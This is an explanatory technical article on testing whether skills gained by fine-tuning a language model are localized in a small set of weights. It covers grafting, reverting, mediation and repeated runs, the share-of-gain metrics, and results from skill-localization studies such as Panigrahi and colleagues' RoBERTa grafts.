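# Testing whether a fine-tuned skill is localized: removal, grafting, repeated runs and mediation

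## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to locate a skill

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text and trains it further on examples of something developers want it to do, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, solving mathematics problems or following instructions. The model gains an ability that it lacked or had only weakly. This gain must come from changes in the model's internal numbers, because training alters nothing else. There may be hundreds of millions or many billions of these numbers, but some researchers claim that nearly all of the gain comes from changes in a small part of them, and that the skill is therefore "localized". If so, it might be possible to remove the skill, move it to another model, or protect it while the model learns something else. But "localized" can refer to several different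 claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each possible token comes next. Some older models, such as RoBERTa, instead compute the probability that each token fills a blank in the text.

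Weights are the numbers that training sets, and once training stops they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular text using the weights, so they differ from one text to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it changes activations only because the new weights produce different ones.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the architecture as a series of additions. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads and a feed-forward block each compute something and add it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to the vector $x$ at a given position:

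$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h(X), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $X$ stands for the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and $h$ runs over the heads in the layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns each token so far a share, forms the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms that sum with its own weight matrices and adds the result to the current position. In "not a good film", a head could carry information from "not" to the position of "good".

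The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Its first matrix turns the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, and a simple nonlinear function converts each number into the activation of one neuron. Its second matrix holds a fixed output vector for each neuron, and the block adds these vectors to the residual stream in proportion to the activations. One can therefore think of a neuron as detecting a pattern and adding its output vector when that pattern appears. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

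Components pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Anything added to the stream early on is therefore available to every component downstream, which matters when interpreting an experiment that changes a model's behavior from one place.

### Base model, weight change, region

The base model is the pretrained model before the fine-tuning under study, with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and the weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The weight change is the difference between them, weight by weight:

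$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

A region is a chosen subset of the weights. It is usually written as a mask $\gamma$, a list with a one for each weight inside the region and a zero for each weight outside it. Multiplying $\gamma$ and the weight change $\Delta$ entry by entry, written $\gamma \odot \Delta$, keeps the part of the change inside the region and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a toy model's four weights are (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.7) before fine-tuning and (0.2, −0.9, 1.4, 0.7) after it, then $\Delta$ = (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0). If the region is $\gamma$ = (0, 0, 1, 0), then $\gamma \odot \Delta$ = (0, 0, 0.9, 0).

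Studies look for very different kinds of region. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, look for individual weights, which may be scattered over the whole network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use whole attention heads and neurons, and Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, use an unbroken span of layers. A few thousand scattered weights and a block of seven neighbouring layers are both small parts of a model, but the scattered weights could be spread across every attention head in the network.

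How the fine-tuning was done also limits where a skill could possibly turn up. In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learns its change as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

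$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 768 by 768 matrix with $r = 8$, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins.

The product $BA$ ordinarily alters every entry of $W_0$, so a change that takes few numbers to describe is not thereby localized within the matrix. Experimenters also choose which matrices to train. Hu and colleagues train only attention matrices and freeze the feed-forward blocks, while *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes a method that directly trains a subset of the weights, applied only to the second matrix of the feed-forward block. In both cases, finding the weight change in those matrices only shows which ones the experimenters chose to train.

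### What papers count as a skill

To locate a skill, researchers need a way to tell whether a model has it, and in practice that measurement defines the skill. Panigrahi and colleagues, who introduced the term "skill localization", treat a skill as the ability to perform one fine-tuning task and measure it by the score on that task's test set. Lee and colleagues use accuracy on mathematics problems.

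Other researchers work with single facts. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) train models on statements, many of them invented, about which actors appear together in a film. They count an answer as correct if the right name is among the model's five most probable tokens.

A skill can also be a tendency in how a model responds. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, study truthfulness and use another model to judge the answers. Sun and colleagues study instruction following. To locate it, they compare the fine-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction, extract a direction from the difference, and, instead of scoring text, measure how closely the base model's activations align with that direction after an intervention.

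The running example is sentiment classification. The training set consists of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. A prompt adds "It was" after the sentence, and the model's answer is whichever of "great" and "terrible" it gives the higher probability. The experiment defines the skill as the increase in accuracy from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

That rise may have little to do with understanding reviews. The base model was trained on a lot of opinionated text, so it may well already distinguish praise from complaint without expressing the distinction as one of the two expected words. Most of the gain from fine-tuning could then come from learning the format. For factual questions, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes improvement on facts the pretrained model already has to adaptation to the task format, and holds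 that only facts new to the model can show new learning. If a paper identifies a region by accuracy alone, it could report that region as the location of sentiment understanding when it might only be where the model learned to output "great".

A score may not even depend on the skill it is supposed to measure. *SKILL2STEER* (2026), a paper on a system that converts written skill descriptions into shifts of a model's activations, reports that the benchmark gain hardly changed when the system was given the wrong description. The gain therefore doesn't measure the content of the particular skill.

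One name can also cover several abilities. Most work on facts treats factual knowledge as a single capability and measures it by recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recalling a fact from recognizing it and finds that the two emerge at different points in training, so a region for "the fact" may be a region for only one of them. The choice of test items can also affect which region is found. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) concludes that different test suites may pick out different subnetworks. Lee and colleagues kept their models and selection rule fixed but mostly got different layers when they replaced one set of mathematics problems with a harder one. Testing a skill alone also doesn't show how it will combine with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines skills that consist of separately learned input vectors, with the model's own weights frozen, and finds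 that two versions of the same operation can both work well alone but not be interchangeable when combined with another skill.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) includes the general requirement, which it calls "metric sufficiency", among the assumptions behind activation experiments. The behavioral measure has to reflect the property of interest. If it picks up format instead, even a perfectly executed localization study will locate format, and no later test can correct the error.

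### Four claims under one word

Suppose that setting just 5,000 weights to their fine-tuned values, and leaving the other hundred million or so at their base values, gives the base model almost the whole gain on film reviews. This supports a claim about compression, namely that a small set of weights is enough and most of the weight change is dispensable for this score. A second set of 5,000 weights, sharing none with the first, might do equally well. The fine-tuned model itself might not depend on the first set at all, if the rest of the weight change produces the same gain in another way.

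Wang and Veitch distinguish being able to control a behavior by editing some location from having found a privileged location for it, and they ask researchers to state which of these they are after. Suppose that adding a suitable vector to the output of one attention head flips the verdict on any review from "terrible" to "great". The behavior can be steered from that head, but the vector need not resemble anything the head produces by itself or have any connection with what fine-tuning changed. Since later components all take their input from the residual stream, adding a suitable vector may have the same effect at dozens of other heads.

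Calling a place both needed and special is a much stronger claim, and a place can be needed without being special. A place is needed if the fine-tuned model loses the skill without it. The matrix that produces the final token scores is needed for sentiment classification, but it is also needed for everything else the model does, so showing that a place is needed does little to locate the skill. For the place to be special as well, removing it should hurt sentiment classification and leave other abilities mostly intact, and other regions of the same size should not work equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate these claims in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An intervention that produces a behavior shows that some component is sufficient to shift the output, but it does not show that the behavior would have failed without that component or that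 no alternative exists.

The strongest claim is that the located part carries out the computation, which here means turning the words of a review into a verdict. A part can be needed, and even special, without doing this. For example, a head might only copy to the final position a verdict that earlier layers have already formed. Removing the head would make the answers fail, even though the earlier layers did the judging. A subtler possibility is specific to fine-tuning. The base model's unchanged weights may do all the judging, and the 5,000 altered weights may only connect the result to the words "great" and "terrible". The weight change would then be small and compact because it doesn't contain the hard part of the skill. Being able to read the verdict from a layer's activations with a simple classifier is also little evidence that the layer computes it. Joshi and colleagues make this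 point about refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.

The claims therefore cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. The weight change for sentiment could be spread over the whole model, with no small region sufficient, while every prediction still passes through a single indispensable attention head. Or the change could compress well into any of a hundred different regions, none of them special.

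### Four tests

Removal means reverting a region of the fine-tuned model to its base values and checking whether the skill disappears while other abilities survive. The result is evidence about whether the region is needed and, when compared with reverting other regions of equal size, whether it is special. Grafting copies a region's fine-tuned values into the base model to see how much of the gain returns, and is the direct test of compression. Repeated runs fine-tune the same base model again with a different random seed or sample of examples to see whether the same region emerges. This is evidence about whether the region is special to the task or an accident of one training run. Mediation measures how much of the effect of fine-tuning passes through a given site in the model's activations. It usually relies on activation patching, which replaces the activations at that site with those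 from another run or model. The result is evidence about control and, less directly, computation.

Grafting and patching are easy to confuse because both move something from a stronger model into a weaker one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares them using a single attention head, taken from a late stage of training and inserted into an early one. Patching copies the head's output on a given prompt, with nothing recomputed in that head, to test whether the output is enough. Grafting copies the head's weights, so the head computes a new output from whatever the early model's own layers supply. This tests whether what the head has learned is enough. In the sentiment example, a head that only relays a verdict computed elsewhere could pass the patching test but fail the grafting test, because the base model might not compute that verdict.

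## Necessary and sufficient regions: definitions and worked cases

Test scores after grafting or reverting a region are easier to interpret as shares of the improvement from fine-tuning than as raw numbers. For example, an accuracy of 80% after a graft is a large improvement if the base model scored 50%, but a negligible one if it scored 78%.

Let $P(\theta)$ be the task score of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $P_{\text{pre}}$ and $P_{\text{ft}}$ be the scores of the base model and the fine-tuned model. The share of gain restored by grafting a region $\gamma$ is

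$$R(\gamma) = \frac{P(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \Delta) - P_{\text{pre}}}{P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

and the share of gain lost by reverting it is

$$L(\gamma) = \frac{P_{\text{ft}} - P(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \gamma \odot \Delta)}{P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

Suppose the base model scores 50% on film reviews and the fine-tuned model scores 90%, a gain of 40 points. If grafting a region raises the base model's score to 80%, then $R$ = 30/40 = 0.75. If reverting a region lowers the fine-tuned model's score to 70%, then $L$ = 20/40 = 0.5.

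Some papers instead report the ratio of the grafted model's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's, which overstates how much of the gain the graft recovers. Panigrahi and colleagues state their main result as recovering at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In the film-review example, 95% of the fine-tuned model's 90% accuracy is 85.5%, which is about 89% of the gain. The base model, with no graft, scores 56% by the same ratio. The share of the gain, $R$, is sensitive to noise when the gain is small. If fine-tuning adds only two points, one point of noise in the test score moves $R$ by 0.5.

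### Reverting a region is grafting everything else

$R$ and $L$ look like two measurements of one region, but $L(\gamma)$ is really a measurement of the rest of the weight change. Since $\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta$,

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} - \gamma \odot \Delta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta - \gamma \odot \Delta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \Delta$$

The expression on the right is the base model with every part of the weight change grafted in except $\gamma$. Its score is therefore $P_{\text{pre}} + R(1-\gamma)\,(P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{pre}})$, by the definition of $R$. Putting that score into the definition of $L$ gives

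$$L(\gamma) = 1 - R(1 - \gamma)$$

This holds exactly, for any network and any score. It also shows why a good graft is no evidence for or against necessity. A graft measures $R(\gamma)$, while necessity depends on $R(1-\gamma)$, the score of a different model that the experimenter may never have built. The regions that Panigrahi and colleagues graft contain fewer than 8,500 weights. Testing whether the tens of millions of other weights could produce the skill without them takes a separate experiment.

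### Four cases

We call the region under study A and the rest of the weight change B, so reverting A leaves the base model with B grafted in. The table shows four possible outcomes when the base model scores 50% and the fine-tuned model scores 90%.

| Case | Graft A only | Revert A (graft B only) | R(A) | L(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| A and B need each other | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
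| The effects of A and B add | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A supports every skill | 90% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

**Either A or B is enough.** Fine-tuning might teach both an attention head (A) and another head several layers later (B) to carry the verdict to the final position. A paper that only grafted A would report that A holds the skill, and one that only reverted A would report that A is irrelevant, though both measurements would be correct. Nief and colleagues found something like this for facts learned in fine-tuning, where either of two routes is sometimes enough.

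Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured this kind of redundancy among individual neurons. They studied six neurons in the open language model Llama-3.1-8B that, after "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. They switched off the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, except four that are active on a large share of all prompts, and then tried every subset of the six. They scored each subset by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from those of the intact model and is zero when nothing changes. The divergence averaged 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. With only the strongest neuron present it was 0.68, which closes about 86% of the gap. But removing any one neuron from the full six, even the strongest, hardly changed the divergence.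 Removing the right two raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

So a group can be necessary even when no single member is. Not every group has this redundancy. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. These experiments removed activations in a single model and involved no fine-tuning, so they show that redundancy occurs in language models but not how common it is in weight changes.

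Some apparent redundancy comes from the choice of score. Suppose the base model prefers "terrible" to "great" by 1 unit of log-odds on a positive review, and that A and B each add 2 units in favor of "great". Either one alone flips the answer, so for this review accuracy gives $R(A)$ = 1 and $L(A)$ = 0. In log-odds, the effects add, and $R(A)$ and $L(A)$ are both 0.5. Anyone who uses accuracy to find that a region is sufficient but unnecessary should check whether the finding holds with a continuous score.

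**The skill requires both A and B.** A might make an early layer write the verdict into the residual stream in a new direction, while B makes a later layer read from that direction. Grafting A alone then produces a verdict that no later component uses, and grafting B alone makes the later layer read from a direction where no verdict has been written. A search that grafts small regions one at a time would discard both, although reverting either one destroys the skill.

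**The effects of A and B add.** Here $R(A)$ and $L(A)$ agree, and the identity explains why. Subtracting $R(A)$ from both sides gives

$$L(A) - R(A) = 1 - \big(R(A) + R(B)\big)$$

The difference between the two shares therefore measures how A interacts with everything else. It is positive when A and B depend on each other, negative when each can substitute for the other, and zero when their separate contributions sum to the whole gain. It does not measure interactions inside A, where the weights may depend on one another completely.

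**A supports every skill.** Suppose fine-tuning also trained the model to sort news by topic and to recognize paraphrases, and all three scores rose from 50% to 90%. A might contain only what the tasks share, such as answering with one of the expected words. Then $R(A)$ and $L(A)$ would both equal 1 on film reviews, and on the other two tasks as well. Measurements on film reviews alone can't reveal this. The experimenter has to compute both shares for other skills using the same mask, and ideally find a second region with the opposite pattern, a result psychologists call a double dissociation.

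### When every sufficient region overlaps a necessary one

Necessity and sufficiency are more closely connected if the weight change is well behaved. For a threshold $t$, a region is sufficient if it restores at least a share $t$ of the gain, and necessary if the rest of the weight change restores less than that, so that $R(1-\gamma) < t$. By the identity, this means $L(\gamma) > 1 - t$. At $t = 0.9$ this is a weak form of necessity, since removing the region only has to lose a little over a tenth of the gain. At $t = 0.1$ removing a necessary region must lose more than 90% of the gain, but any region that restores a tenth of the gain counts as sufficient. The result below holds at every threshold, provided both definitions use the same one.

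If grafting a region always restores at least as much of the skill as grafting any part of it, then a region N is necessary exactly when it shares at least one weight with every sufficient region.

To see this, suppose that N is necessary and that some sufficient region S shares no weight with it. S then lies in the rest of the weight change. Since adding changes never hurts, grafting all of the rest restores at least as much as grafting S, so the rest is sufficient. But N being necessary means that the rest is not sufficient, so no such S exists. Conversely, suppose that every sufficient region overlaps N. The rest of the weight change doesn't overlap N, so it isn't sufficient, and N is therefore necessary.

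Under this assumption, the single experiment of reverting N tests every region that avoids N, because the rest of the weight change contains all of them. Nobody could graft each of those regions separately. Conversely, if two sufficient regions have no weights in common, neither is necessary.

*Health and Disease Are Dynamic Complex-Adaptive States* describes a similar rule from epidemiology, which Rothman stated in 1976. Various sets of causes may each be sufficient for a disease, and a cause present in all of them is necessary. For a single weight, the two rules are the same. A region of many weights can be necessary even if different sufficient regions overlap it at different weights, which is how six neurons can be jointly necessary even though each is dispensable on its own.

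When adding changes can hurt, only half of the result holds. N is still necessary if every sufficient region overlaps it, because that half doesn't depend on adding changes being harmless. But a region can now be necessary even when a region entirely outside it is sufficient. Suppose the weight change has three parts: S produces the verdicts, H pushes every answer toward "terrible", and N cancels H. The full weight change gives 90%, and so does S alone, but S and H without N give 55%. Reverting N therefore loses 35 of the 40 points, and $L(N)$ = 0.875. Someone who ran only a removal study would conclude that most of the skill depends on N, although S alone gives the base model the whole skill.

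Some evidence suggests that real weight changes break the assumption. Panigrahi and colleagues report that their grafted models often do much better than the fully fine-tuned model on data from outside the training distribution, so adding the rest of the weight change lowers those scores. The evidence is weaker on data like the training set. In one sentence-classification task with few training examples, the graft reached 91.7% and full fine-tuning 91.2%, but both scores varied by about 1.2 points across training samples. Checking the assumption for every pair of regions is impossible, but refuting it can be easy. $R$ is 0 for an empty graft and 1 for a full graft, so a value clearly above 1 or below 0 shows that adding some of the weight change hurts.

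### Reverting, zeroing and replacing with the mean

Reverting a region to its pretrained weights tests what fine-tuning contributed through that region. Many experiments instead set the region to zero, which also removes what pretraining put there. In the earlier toy model of four weights, fine-tuning left the fourth weight unchanged at 0.7, so reverting it does nothing. Setting it to zero might ruin the model. If it does, the model uses that weight, but fine-tuning did not produce the skill by changing it.

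In experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues, a small region was sufficient only when the remaining weights kept their pretrained values. In that setting, a region containing 0.01% of the weights recovered most of the fine-tuned performance. When they instead set the remaining weights to zero, without retraining, even regions containing 90% of the weights captured none of the skill.

A third method, mean replacement, sets a component's activation to its average over many texts. This removes the information the component carries about the particular text but keeps its typical output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on positive reviews and 4 on negative ones. Replacing both values with 5, the mean over a balanced set, removes the distinction. Setting the activation to zero would also remove it, but later layers may never have received that value in training, which could cause some of the damage.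 The mean depends on which texts are averaged. Over positive reviews alone it would be 6, so later layers would receive the value for a positive review whatever the text.

Mean replacement and reverting can give different results for the same component. If fine-tuning only made a neuron raise the scores of the words "great" and "terrible" by a constant amount, mean replacement preserves that increase and shows no effect. Reverting the neuron's weights removes the increase, and accuracy may fall sharply.

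Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use mean replacement to define necessity. They study how the Pythia models, a family of open language models, learn to continue "the key to the cabinet" with "is" and "the keys to the cabinet" with "are". Let $G$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb, in log probability, and $G_{\text{mean}}$ the preference after mean replacement of a component. Necessity is then

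$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}$$

This resembles $L$, but it compares the loss with having no preference at all, whereas $L$ compares it with the base model. A component that the base model already relied on and that fine-tuning did not change could have a necessity near 1 and an $L$ of exactly zero.

The meaning of "sufficient" varies even more. Yao and colleagues call a component sufficient if giving it the activations from the "keys" sentence, while the rest of the model runs normally, shifts the prediction for the "key" sentence about as much as changing the noun would. Shilov and colleagues require a group of neurons to preserve the prediction while nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the same layers are off, which is a harder test and closer to grafting. Yao and colleagues avoid that kind of test because it is hard to define "everything else" for a single component.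 For a weight mask, everything else is $1 - \gamma$. The identity between $L$ and $R$ depends on that definition and on using base values for whatever is left out in both experiments. It doesn't carry over to a necessity score from mean replacement and a sufficiency score from swapped activations, because those scores come from different interventions.

### Where the terms come from

Biologists asked these questions about brains long before anyone asked them about trained networks. Early in the twentieth century, Karl Lashley taught rats to run mazes and then destroyed parts of their cortex. Their memory suffered only after large lesions, wherever he made them, and he concluded that the memory trace, or engram, had no single location. But small lesions would also leave the memory intact if several small regions could each support it alone, as in the case where either region is enough.

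Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, turned "necessary" and "sufficient" into explicit tests for a neuron that commands a behavior. After recording the neuron during the behavior, researchers should test necessity by removing it and checking whether the usual stimulus still produces the response, and test sufficiency by firing it in its normal pattern and checking whether the complete behavior follows. Kupfermann and Weiss already allowed for groups of neurons that pass both tests when their individual neurons fail, and proposed calling such a group a "command system".

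For memory, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, set out four criteria that Martin and colleagues had proposed for showing that changed connections between neurons store a memory:

- Detectability: learning should produce measurable changes in the strength of connections.
- Mimicry: making the same changes in an untrained animal should create the memory.
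- Anterograde intervention: preventing the changes should prevent learning.
- Retrograde intervention: disrupting the changes afterwards should erase the memory.

Detectability is trivial in a fine-tuned model, because subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the change exactly. Mimicry corresponds to grafting, and retrograde intervention corresponds to reverting. Anterograde intervention would mean freezing a region during fine-tuning, and neither $R$ nor $L$ measures the effect of doing so. If the model still learns the skill, it may have used other weights, so the result does not show where unrestricted training would have put the skill. None of the criteria, as listed, requires that the changes serve only one memory, so a region that supports every skill could satisfy them all.

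Abraham and colleagues find that most of the evidence from brains comes from preventing changes, and that there is very little evidence that mimicry is possible. The closest attempt restored a fear memory by restoring the strength of particular auditory connections. Mimicry is easy to test in a neural network, since anyone with both sets of weights can copy a region exactly. Erasure is ambiguous in both settings. Abraham and colleagues note that when weakening a pathway abolishes a memory, the critical changes may lie elsewhere and the weakened pathway may just fail to retrieve them. Erasing an attention head that relays a verdict formed in earlier layers creates the same difficulty.

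Some biologists object to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists misapply a term that expresses equivalence in formal logic. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square. They propose "indispensable" and "inducing" instead. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it, and don't mean it as a definition. Their reading seems right for $R$ and $L$ too, which are results of interventions.

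Anderson and Sternberg concede that in a population of neurons, one subset might be responsible for the effect of activation and another for the effect of inhibition. The same problem arises for a region of thousands of weights. The overlap result limits the problem when adding changes never hurts, because a sufficient subset and a necessary subset must then overlap. If adding changes can hurt, the two subsets can be entirely separate, as S and N were in the example above.

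Grace Lindsay raises a different objection in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter. She writes that sufficiency "is always a conditional claim", because activating a brain area produces a behavior only when many other circuits are in suitable states, and experimenters rarely know what those states are. With grafting, experimenters know the main condition precisely, because it is the weights they left at base values. But a region that is sufficient in one base model might do nothing in another.

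Claims that a part is unnecessary also depend on the conditions tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* makes this point about the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need it, but their experiments showed only that it was dispensable under the conditions they used. Researchers relying on these studies could have missed that it can be sufficient for retrieval. Similarly, a region with $L$ = 0 on ordinary film reviews might still be indispensable for sarcastic ones.

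## Putting the skill into the base model: grafting tests

Panigrahi and colleagues based their claim of skill localization on grafts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks. Seven tasks involve a single sentence, such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) or which topic a news item covers (AG News), and six involve a pair, such as judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). They trained on 64 or 4,096 examples per class and averaged each result over five random samples of the data. They froze the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so only the layers in between could acquire the skill.

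### Searching for the region

For a budget of $s$ weights, the search looks for the mask that gives the lowest task loss $\mathcal{L}$ after grafting:

$$\min_{\gamma \in \{0,1\}^d} \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \Delta) \quad \text{with at most } s \text{ ones in } \gamma$$

Nobody could try every mask, and gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, which zeros and ones don't. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore gave each weight $j$ a real number $S_j$ and passed it through the sigmoid function $\sigma(S_j) = 1/(1+e^{-S_j})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They started from a mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ containing the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning had moved furthest, and defined

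$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - \gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S)$$

At first $\sigma(S)$ is almost zero everywhere, so $\gamma$ is almost equal to $\gamma_{\text{base}}$. Raising $S_j$ removes weight $j$ from the region if it started inside and adds it if it started outside. The search took only 100 gradient steps, which kept the number of these changes small. The final regions contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

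The gradient shows which weights the search adds. For a weight outside the starting mask,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_j}\,\Delta_j\,\sigma(S_j)\,(1-\sigma(S_j))$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss at the current grafted model, and the second is how far fine-tuning moved the weight. If their product is strongly negative, moving the weight to its fine-tuned value would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises $S_j$. A weight that moved far stays out of the graft if the move didn't affect the task. All the factors are small, which is presumably why the learning rate had to be ten million.

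The search only chooses which fine-tuned values to copy and never alters them, although choosing among some 85 million values with task data might itself supply part of the skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues skipped the search and grafted only the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, small regions did much worse.

### How much of the gain came back

With 4,096 examples per class, average accuracy on the single-sentence tasks was 92.0% after full fine-tuning and 91.3% after the graft. On the sentence-pair tasks, it was 84.3% and 80.9%. Each graft reached at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score, as the paper claims. With 64 examples per class, the grafts for three of the 13 tasks reached only 93% or 94%.

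Converting these ratios into shares of the gain restored requires the base model's accuracy, which the paper doesn't tabulate. But for four tasks it reports scores after grafting a random region of the same size. Those scores hardly varied between data samples, and random regions ten times as large gave almost the same results, so the scores are probably close to the base model's own. The table uses them in place of the base model's scores. QQP scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches.

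| Task | Random region | Fisher region | Learned region | Fine-tuned model | Learned region as ratio to fine-tuned | Share of gain restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 96% | 88% |

The two measures differ because the ratio also counts what the base model could already do. If $\rho$ is the ratio, the shortfalls are related by

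$$1 - R = (1 - \rho)\,\frac{P_{\text{ft}}}{P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

For QNLI the fraction on the right is 88.0/37.3, or about 2.4, so a shortfall of just under 4% in the ratio becomes a 9% shortfall in the gain. For SST-2 the fraction is 6.4, so a graft that reached exactly 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy would have met a 95% criterion while restoring only 68% of the gain. The actual graft restored far more. If random regions do restore a little of the gain, the true floor is lower and the shares in the table are slightly too small.

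These results still support the claim about compression. Fewer than 8,500 weights restored about 90% or more of the gain on all four tasks, while random regions of equal size restored almost none of it. The Fisher region is a harder comparison than random regions. It contains the weights with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the model's predicted probabilities. Here it was computed in the pretrained model. Measured from the same floor, the Fisher region restored 90% of the gain on SST-2, 54% on AG News, 39% on QNLI and 19% on QQP. It shared few weights with the learned region, only about 8 to 11% of the two regions combined. So a mostly different set of weights did nearly as well on film reviews (SST-2), but the learned region did much better on the sentence-pair tasks (QNLI and QQP).

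Enlarging the region raised scores only slowly. On QNLI, a graft of 1% of the weights, a hundred times the original size, scored 86.5%, recovering 96% of the gain. The remaining 4% depends on changes spread over the other 99% of the weights. The region also had to be somewhat larger when there was more training data. With up to 50,000 examples per class, Panigrahi and colleagues used 0.03% of the weights, and the QNLI graft scored 88.9%, against 91.8% for the fine-tuned model.

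The region's 8,500 weights are enough to reach accuracy close to full fine-tuning, even though the graft falls short of it. When the researchers trained only these weights in the base model, accuracy on QNLI reached 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for the graft. The grafted values were probably less effective because fine-tuning had adjusted them alongside all the other weights, and the graft leaves out those other changes.

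A skill can be trained in parameters other than those where ordinary fine-tuning puts it. BitFit, a method that trains only the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), reached 87.8% on QNLI. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model into the base model, the grafted model performed poorly.

### Whether the graft reproduces the fine-tuned model

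Two models can have similar accuracy but give different answers, so Panigrahi and colleagues also counted how often the grafted and fine-tuned models chose the same label. They report average agreement of 95.2% for single-sentence tasks and 88.9% for sentence-pair tasks in their table, but 93% and 86% in their text.

On QNLI, the fine-tuned and grafted models agreed on 88.9% of test items. QNLI has only two labels, so exactly one model is right on each of the other 11.1%. Since the fine-tuned model is 3.3 points more accurate overall, it alone is right on about 7.2% of all items, and the grafted model alone is right on about 3.9%. The grafted model therefore corrects around a third of the fine-tuned model's errors but makes a larger number of new ones. It is a somewhat different classifier, which can't be seen from its accuracy alone.

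The grafted and fine-tuned models differ more in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. To measure this, expected calibration error groups predictions by the probability the model assigned to them, then averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group, weighted by group size. The error fell from 10.2% in the fine-tuned model to 1.0% in the grafted one on QNLI, from 7.5% to 2.5% across the single-sentence tasks, and from 13.2% to 3.6% across the pair tasks.

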